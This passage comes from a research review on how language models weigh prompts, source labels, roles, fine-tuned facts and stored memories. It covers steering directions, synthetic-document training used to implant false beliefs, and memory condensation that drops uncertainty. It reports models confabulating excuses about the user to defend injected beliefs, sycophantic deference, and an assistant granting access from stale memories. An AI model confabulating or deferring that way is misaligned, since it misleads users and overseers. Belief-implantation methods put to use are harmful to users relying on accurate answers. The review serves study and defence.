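where $h \cdot v$ measures how far the state extends along the direction and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to take out. With only two numbers, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $h \cdot v = 3$. Full removal ($\alpha = 1$) gives $(0, 4)$, and half removal gives $(1.5, 4)$. If an answer changes after removal but not after the removal of a random direction, the direction probably matters for that answer.

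Patching is a related test, in which researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, used it to find where a model chooses between the prompt and its stored knowledge:

1. They gave the model a false statement (London is the capital of France), an instruction to ignore the context, and the question. The right response was Paris.
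2. They gave it the same statement and question with an instruction to listen only to the context. The right response was now London.
3. They replaced some activations in one run with those from the other.
4. If the answer changed, those activations helped to carry the instruction.

The researchers first trained versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 to answer from either the prompt or stored knowledge, as instructed. The trained models followed both instructions in 85% to 95% of cases. In each model, the researchers found a single direction, in a single layer, that controlled which source the answer came from. The same direction worked in versions of the models without the extra training, and with prompts that didn't say which source to use.

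The direction controls how much the model relies on the prompt, whether or not the prompt is true. Pushing the model towards its stored knowledge on every question would therefore act like a warning that makes it discount true and false passages equally.

General warnings such as "be careful" may work by moving the model along this direction, but unlike the instructions in the experiment, they don't tell the model which source to use. An experimenter could test this idea by measuring how far an ordinary warning moves the model along the direction, and whether it moves the model further when the passage is false.

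### Imitating an endorsement

Kumar and Chopra applied these methods to source labels, using the five open models in their study. Their main authority direction combines the shifts produced by notes that endorse a right answer and notes that endorse a wrong one:

$$v_{\text{auth}} \propto (\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N).$$

The average $\mu_N$ comes from prompts with no note, $\mu_C$ from prompts with a note in which a verified source endorses the correct answer, and $\mu_W$ from prompts in which the same source endorses the wrong one. Because the direction includes both kinds of note, it should represent whether an answer is endorsed rather than which one.

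At the most effective settings, adding this direction to prompts that contained no note changed 58.8% of right answers to wrong ones in OLMo-3.1, 32.7% in GPT-OSS, 19.0% in OLMo-2 and 16.1% in Qwen3.5. Random directions changed the results by no more than one or two points, so general disturbance doesn't explain the effect.

The experiment shows that adding the direction can make a model abandon an answer, but not that the model acted as if a source had endorsed the other one. No note was present, so there was no endorsed answer to accept. Each question had only two options, so a model that gave up the right one could only choose the wrong one. OLMo-3.1 also had the highest flip rate, and many of its right answers were probably guesses.

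Kumar and Chopra ran a more direct test by removing the authority direction. Qwen3.5 correctly answered that a furlong contains ten chains, changed this to eight after a verified-source note, and returned to ten after the removal. Across their trivia questions, removal cut Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. The reductions were smaller in OLMo-2 (82.8% to 53.3%), OLMo-3.1 (83.4% to 64.0%) and GPT-OSS (59.9% to 44.0%). Some of the recovered answers were dubious. For example, OLMo-3.1 gave Barack Obama's birth year as 1959 and then added 1961, and the scoring program counted this response as correct.

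Kumar and Chopra say they didn't test whether the models could still benefit from correct sources after the direction was removed. If the direction represents endorsement in general, removing it should also weaken the effect of a true attribution to the Minor Planet Center.

### Separating a source from a user

Kumar and Chopra tested whether models process a source's endorsement and a user's in the same way. They fitted a direction for each, then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. As a control, they also removed the assistant axis, the direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it plays. The table shows the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

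| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
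| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS show the clearest separation. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction lowered agreement with the wrong source from about 96% to 18%, and removing the user direction lowered agreement with the wrong user from about 34% to 18%. The user effect looks much smaller in the table mainly because the model agreed with the user less often before the removal. In Qwen3.5, agreement fell to about 17% in both cases. These rates are somewhat below the two models' error rates without a note in the main test, so each removal roughly cancelled the effect of the matching cue.

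OLMo-3.1 only partly fits the pattern. Removing the user direction did not affect agreement with the source, as expected if the two were separate. But removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

The two directions are also almost identical geometrically, which makes their different effects hard to explain. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the source and user directions it was 0.914 in Qwen3.5, 0.995 in GPT-OSS and 0.901 in OLMo-3.1, at the layers used for the table. If two directions of length one have cosine similarity $c$, removing one from the other leaves a remainder of length

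$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

For GPT-OSS, this is about 0.10, so removing the user direction should eliminate about 90% of the average shift that the source note causes. But removing it reduced agreement with the source by only 9.4 points.

Kumar and Chopra suggest, as an interpretation and not a finding, that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, and that the small difference between them represents who made it. But if the large shared part caused most of the source's influence, removing it through the user direction should have weakened that influence much more than it did.

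Some evidence does suggest that the shared part matters. When a user kept repeating a false assumption, adding the authority direction raised the share of conversations in which the model eventually gave in from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. These results are again from the strongest settings, and a weaker push at the same layer lowered GPT-OSS's rate to 24.5%. In one published example, GPT-OSS was counted as giving in because it got stuck in repetitive loops and never corrected the user, so some of the increase may come from the model breaking down.

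A second method avoids removing the shared part. Let $s$ be the average shift caused by a source's endorsement and $u$ the average shift caused by a user's. Kumar and Chopra calculated

$$m = \frac{s + u}{2}, \qquad d = (s - u) - \text{the part of } (s - u) \text{ along } m.$$

The direction $d$ contains what differs between the two speakers after what their endorsements have in common is removed. It was fitted on 800 prompts and tested on 512 others. Each test added or subtracted $d$ at the tokens of the note and left the text unchanged. The table uses the reported-speech wording, which quotes the same claim from either speaker, and gives figures in percentage points.

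| Model | Gap between source and user | Source prompt pushed towards user | User prompt pushed towards source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

The push towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap. It also worked with the other two wordings and at neighbouring layers, while pushes at random tokens in Qwen3.5 had almost no effect. This is the best evidence that models internally represent who made a claim and that this representation affects whether they accept it.

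However, at five neighbouring layers in OLMo-3.1, the push towards the user reduced agreement by 7.0, 14.0, 19.4, 14.0 and 7.0 points. Measurements are seldom that symmetrical, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

### The exceptions: OLMo-2 and Gemma-4

In OLMo-2, removing the assistant axis reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. Kumar and Chopra therefore leave this model out of their conclusion that source and user endorsements work differently.

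The OLMo-2 result may not be stable. In a later test with 47 questions, the researchers removed the assistant axis at three layers, including the one that had produced the 70.1-point drop, and reported the layer with the lowest rate of wrong answers, where the reduction was only 0.7 points. The two tests used different questions and separately fitted directions, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain such a large gap. The OLMo-2 results are therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that the default assistant character controls deference to sources.

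In Gemma-4, neither adding nor removing the authority direction had a reliable effect, even though a verified-source note flipped most of the model's right answers. Adding it flipped 10.6% of right answers in one run but only 1.7% in a repeat run. Removing it lowered agreement with the wrong source from 58.7% to 55.8% on trivia. The researchers didn't test separate source and user directions in this model.

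Yet the activations along Gemma-4's direction increased as the note got stronger, from a hedged suggestion to a verified source. A direction can reflect what is in the prompt without controlling the answer, so finding a property in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the property decides the answer.

Perhaps no single direction works for every question in Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra cite a study of medical questions by Joswin and colleagues, in which the activation shift from a particular question reproduced many of the wrong answers caused by a professional's authority, but the average shift across questions had little effect.

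### The default assistant and the rigorous scholar

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, January 2026) introduces the assistant axis, which measures how close a model is to its default character. Researchers calculate it by averaging the model's activations while it behaves as its usual assistant, then subtracting its average activations while it fully plays other characters.

Kumar and Chopra used the axis to check whether models follow sources only because they are playing a helpful assistant. The authority direction was nearly perpendicular to the axis in all five models. In four of them, removing the axis at the layers used for removing the authority direction changed agreement with a wrong source by at most 1.1 points in the main trivia test. In the three models checked for accuracy, removing the axis changed scores by no more than a point on MMLU-Pro and on a set of school maths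 problems. One of these accuracy tests had 300 questions and the other had 200, so Kumar and Chopra could easily have missed a change of several points.

These results don't show what happens when a prompt tells a model that it is a rigorous scholar. Removing the assistant axis takes away information about how close the model is to its default character, but doesn't make it a scholar. The model may then not be playing any recognisable character. A scholar and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese could also both be far from the default assistant, and the axis alone might not distinguish them.

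*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, uses activation directions to monitor and control individual character traits, such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, rather than whole characters. Reducing the tendency to make things up could affect factual answers, since the model might more often answer "I don't know." But neither a trait direction nor a role can supply a fact that the model never learned.

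Mammen and colleagues, whom Kumar and Chopra also cite, studied something closer to an expert role. They fitted a direction from the difference between expert and novice styles of answering, and subtracting it made models less likely to follow misleading endorsements. This links an expert style to deference to experts, but it doesn't show that adding an expert style makes a model's own answers more accurate.

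A direct test would compare the model's activations on "You are a rigorous scholar" with those on filler text of the same length, and fit a direction from the difference. It would then add that direction to prompts without the role, remove it from prompts with the role, and count corrections and flips. If the direction changed the wording of answers but not their accuracy, the role would mainly affect style. The test should also include questions with false premises, to check whether the role suppresses corrections.

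### When an internal state outweighs the prompt

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) made a model's internal state conflict with the written request. The prompt asked for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, but Ou altered the model's activations to represent a request about another topic, such as a quark, and nothing in the text revealed the change.

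Ou tested six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four of which wrote haiku clear enough to score. With no warning in the prompt, 99% of these haiku were about the planted topic. Ou then added warnings, one of which named the topic the user had requested.

| Warning | Planted topic only | Both topics | Requested topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
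| Names the requested topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Asks the model to re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Says that something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

A warning that named the truth worked no better than a vague one. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few points, because each row covers only 32 combinations of model and topics, with three nearly identical attempts at each. But all three warnings clearly failed in most cases.

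A control shows that the warning was clear enough. When Ou wrote the wrong request in plain text instead of planting it, the warning that named the other topic led the model to switch in 6 of 8 cases. The same kind of written correction could not override the planted request.

The right answer in this experiment was the topic the user had asked for, not a fact about the world, so the rates are little evidence of how often a written fact would correct one stored in the model. Ordinary prompts also can't edit activations this way, and the results don't suggest that a role creates an equally strong internal state. They do show that written evidence, even when specific and true, can fail to override a state already inside the model.

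A later correction sometimes worked better. In three further tests on one model, the planted instruction concerned the language or form of the answer, or told the model not to write a haiku. When the user's next message specifically named the true request, the model complied each time. In its written reasoning, the model still treated the planted instruction as real and explained the correction by saying that the user had changed their mind.

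The models gave similar explanations in the main experiment. One model invented a story about the user, such as a slip or a change of mind, in 46% of its written reasoning after the explicit warning, compared with 8% after the vague warning. A reader who saw only the reasoning could easily conclude that the user had asked for the planted topic.

Measuring attention would also be misleading. In the model Ou examined most closely, the planted topic increased attention to the topic the user had requested by a factor of two to three. Blocking that attention made no difference to the haiku, although blocking it in an unaltered run made the model lose the topic entirely.

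Ou found the same split in heads that copy names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads normally attend to "Mary" and copy it. After an edit that planted the name "Alice", they still attended to "Mary" at least as strongly as before, but they passed on "Alice".

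## Does the effect last, and what changes if the fact or character is trained in?

A fact or a role in a prompt affects answers only while the model can read it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to later conversations. To get an older model to answer that Saturn has 285 moons, a developer could put the number in every prompt or fine-tune the model on it.

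A model given a new count of a planet's moons in its prompt still has the old count stored and can return to it when challenged. Training can overwrite the old count, which helps if the new one is right but makes a false one harder to correct. Even a correct count will go out of date when astronomers find more moons.

### Training in a fact with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is further training on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to give Llama-3.3-70B false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has four steps:

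1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. The model then thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
3. Put a marker at the start of each document, and mix the 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
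4. Train the model to predict each token from the ones before it.

The last step minimises the same kind of quantity as the model's original training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is token $t$ and the sum leaves out the marker. A bakery manual that gives 450°F as the usual setting is easier to predict for a model that treats 450°F as normal, so training moves the weights in that direction. The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.

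Training a claim into a model takes far more text than putting it in a prompt. The documents for one claim come to about 20 million tokens, and the model usually began to answer as if the claim were true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With the number of documents fixed, using more varied documents hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts.

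When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the synthetic training documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, the model adopted the claims about equally well. In a prompt, by contrast, Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" label had a large effect. But the synthetic documents all supported the same claim, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a good source and a bad one disagree.

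### How deep does the change go?

Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if it behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They compared three ways of giving a model 24 false facts: synthetic documents, a system prompt, and AlphaEdit, which directly rewrites selected weights to link a subject to a new answer. The system prompt for each fact was the most effective of 20 that Claude had written.

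The first test was whether the model used the fact in related tasks. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except on the least plausible claims. Direct weight editing mostly failed. Prompting seems to do better here than in the earlier finding that models often ignore a counterfactual premise in multi-step questions, but these prompts were chosen to be as convincing as possible.

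The second test was whether models would keep asserting the false fact when challenged. The researchers told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. The comparison is a little unfair to prompting, because the challenge is a new instruction that conflicts with the old one, and a model can reasonably follow it. Still, the prompted model could return to its stored answer, which the trained model apparently relied on much less.

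Reasoning for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce the trained Qwen3-32B models' use of the false facts. In one case, the reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still chose 450°F.

The third test applied classifiers to the model's internal activations. A simple classifier, trained on activations for ordinary true and false statements, usually labelled the implanted facts as true after either prompting or document training. A stricter classifier, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true facts, detected most of the falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible document-trained claims: all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually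 often and the classifier may have picked up traces of that.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge stayed brittle under all three methods. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that false law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A plausible reason is that the original training data supports the true law in many ways, such as through planetary orbits, and the new documents can't replace all of that support. The probability that a model gave the false answer before training predicted the training's success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures, so prior odds matter for training as well as for prompting.

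### Knowing where a claim came from

A fact in a prompt also differs from a trained one in that the model can identify the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to remove this difference. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a marked field containing its fact. They then put new false facts in the same field and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source.

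On simple questions, the original model did this in 9% of responses. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. In a separate test with 80 facts, the original model went along with the claim in 30% of responses but left out its source in only 8%. Much of the change therefore came from the model no longer attributing the claim to the prompt. Someone who wants correct answers may prefer the original behaviour, because readers know what to check when an answer begins "according to the information provided".

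The new model still resisted challenges less well than one trained on documents about the specific fact. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This improved the scores, but they acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger's analysis of the model's activations seems to conflict with the results from Slocum and colleagues' first classifier. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the prompt made words such as "false" and "wrong" more prominent in the activations, as if the model had detected the error. But the two teams used different models, prompts and measures. Also, when the original model wouldn't assert a false fact, Sutradhar and Roger measured its activations while it processed text that the trained model had written.

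### Does a trained falsehood reach later decisions?

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They trained each model on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per false fact, and trained a matched copy on the true capitals. Each model then took part in a guessing game:

1. A board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model never saw the board.
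2. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picked the city that best matched the seven answers.

Paris and Berlin would be on opposite sides in four of the seven questions. For Berlin to beat Paris, the model would have to favour Berlin's side in at least three of those four, or in two with a favourable tie-break. The table gives percentages for five of the eight models.

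| Model | Prefers false capital when tested directly | False city picked: true training | False city picked: false training | Right city picked: true training | Right city picked: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
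| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

The models almost always preferred the false capital when completing a sentence about it, but the false city won few of the games. In *Believe It or Not*, by contrast, trained facts readily affected related tasks. One likely reason is that Tian and Rizoiu trained on short statements, while Slocum and colleagues used varied documents and found that variety helped a model apply a fact in new settings. The models also differ in size, and the game registers an effect only when several answers agree.

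After training on false facts, Gemma picked the right city 26.4 percentage points less often but the false one only 10.3 points more often, so the increase in false-city picks understates the damage. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may yield a third city.

A correct direct answer doesn't rule out an effect either. With half as many false statements, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its average log-probability margin in favour of the false capital in those cases had risen from −18.4 to −0.15 per token, which left it almost evenly split. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model's pick changed from a correct one to the false capital.

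Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the training with true statements. In one experiment, this brought the preference for the true capital back to at least 96.4%, but the models picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Copies that had never been trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. However, only 25 of 825 boards ended with the false capital, and the models did badly even on questions where both capitals gave the same answer. They seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question, rather than kept the false fact despite the correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

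### A story that outlasts its number

A second experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires.

After a Qwen3.5 model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 included the false number, 183, so searching for it would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

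Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" and the correct count of 24 still led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of responses. Passages with the inflated count but accurate legal wording led to no such claims. Correcting only the number could therefore leave the misleading wording in place.

The effect on decisions is less clear. When asked how many people had been charged, the models trained on false posts gave answers on the wrong side of a fixed threshold in 86 of 96 tests, compared with 68 for the models trained on unrelated text and 48 for the models trained on corrected posts. The false posts made the decisions worse, but most of the errors could have occurred without them.

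### Training a model to be warm

Training can also change a model's character without teaching it new facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

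They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'.

| What the user added to the question | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

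The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but most of these averages are near or below the bottom of that range. They are still large for training meant to change only style. By topic, the increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine.

The researchers' definition of warmth included "validating language", which may explain part of the rise in agreement with users. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may also learn to endorse their beliefs. This explains less of the increase on questions where the user expressed no feelings or beliefs.

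Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, and Llama-3.1-70B improved most clearly. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point increase to 7.0.

Prompted expert roles changed accuracy by a few points at most, but they differ from warmth training in both trait and method, so comparing the two can't separate those effects. Ibrahim and colleagues provide a better comparison because they also gave three models the warmth instructions as a system prompt. The harm was generally smaller and less consistent than after training, but when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B. A prompted character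 can evidently affect accuracy considerably when it changes whether the model will contradict someone.

Standard benchmarks would have missed most of this effect. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and a set of school maths problems, except that the smallest one dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. But they made more mistakes in conversation, especially when the user was sad or mistaken, so they seem to have withheld knowledge more than lost it.

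### A false belief that belongs to Qwen

A role might have a much larger effect if the model had learned what that particular character believes. An informal research note on a forum, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, tested this by training Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 holds some belief and that the belief is false. One such belief was that lipoic acid isn't a cofactor (a helper molecule) for a certain enzyme.

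The weights then contained both the true answer and the information that Qwen3 gets it wrong. The model gave the false answer more often when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3 than when the prompt identified it as Claude, another company's assistant, or when there was no system prompt. An instruction to role-play as Qwen3 had the strongest effect. The model's stated identity therefore affected which stored information it used.

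This fits the idea that a role determines which of its stored answers a model gives, as the agents' names did in Joshi and colleagues' toy experiment. "You are a rigorous scholar" is a weaker cue because the training data contains no single set of answers associated with that scholar.

The effect was much smaller when the false belief could harm the user, such as one about when a toxic gas can form. Some harmless beliefs were also exceptions. The model hardly adopted one about haemoglobin, and telling it that it was Claude didn't change how often it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't give the false answer itself.

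The researchers consider the overall result negative because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They add that the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like the Qwen3 in the documents. That would still be an effect of role framing, but it wouldn't show that the model was predicting its own character's mistakes.

### Drift in a long conversation

An effect can also last for a long time without training if the text that caused it stays in the conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas, requests with safety risks and political issues, then asked again after giving them something to discuss or read.

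After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it with information, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Reading without debate had smaller effects. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the six models tested did their own research, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their positions.

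The smallest of these changes may be partly noise, since even gibberish in a prompt can change answers. The largest are hard to explain that way. Most of the questions have no agreed right answer, so the results can't show whether the models became more accurate. They also don't show that factual answers would change as much, because a model may have a much firmer stored answer about the capital of France than about gun control.

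Geng and colleagues also measured which actions the models chose, such as which tool to use for a task. During persuasion, the models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

### How a remark becomes a stored fact

A new conversation normally removes this influence, but some assistants save information in a separate memory. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to condense conversations into short statements, which the assistant reads later. A passing remark can therefore affect answers long after the conversation ends, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

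*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) shows how condensing a remark can remove the signs that it was uncertain. When a user mentioned that Alice had been promoted to administrator, the memory system mem0 stored an unqualified statement that Alice had administrator clearance, without recording who had made the claim or how tentatively.

A stored statement can cause trouble even if it was true when it was made. In one test, Alice had been an administrator but lost that status in a session the memory system did not process. Both mem0 and LangMem kept the old statement in all four test sessions, with nothing to show that it was out of date. An assistant using these memories then granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, although she was no longer entitled to any of them. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products updated the record and the assistant granted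 none.

Kwon then tested different wordings of the memory on five models. The models granted 81% of requests when the memory was a flat statement, and the same share when it had a forged "system of record" label. With "Alice is probably an admin", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Kwon concludes that models respond to how confidently the memory is worded, not to its source.

That result is compatible with the large effects of source labels on trivia questions. The models knew nothing else about Alice, so a bare statement was enough to make them grant every request that an administrator could make, and a label couldn't increase the effect further. On trivia, the models had their own answers, and a label could help persuade them to accept a false claim instead.

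The usual remedies worked poorly. Marking the memory as unverified had little or no effect on some models. Telling models not to trust the memory prevented wrong decisions, but it also produced an extreme form of the general distrust that warnings can cause. When the memory was correct, every model referred every request to someone else.

Keeping the user's original words preserved the uncertainty. Letting the assistant compare the memory with an official staff directory worked better still, and all three models tested made the right decision every time. These are small, artificial scenarios by a single researcher. The directory was also always correct, so they don't show what would happen if both records were out of date.
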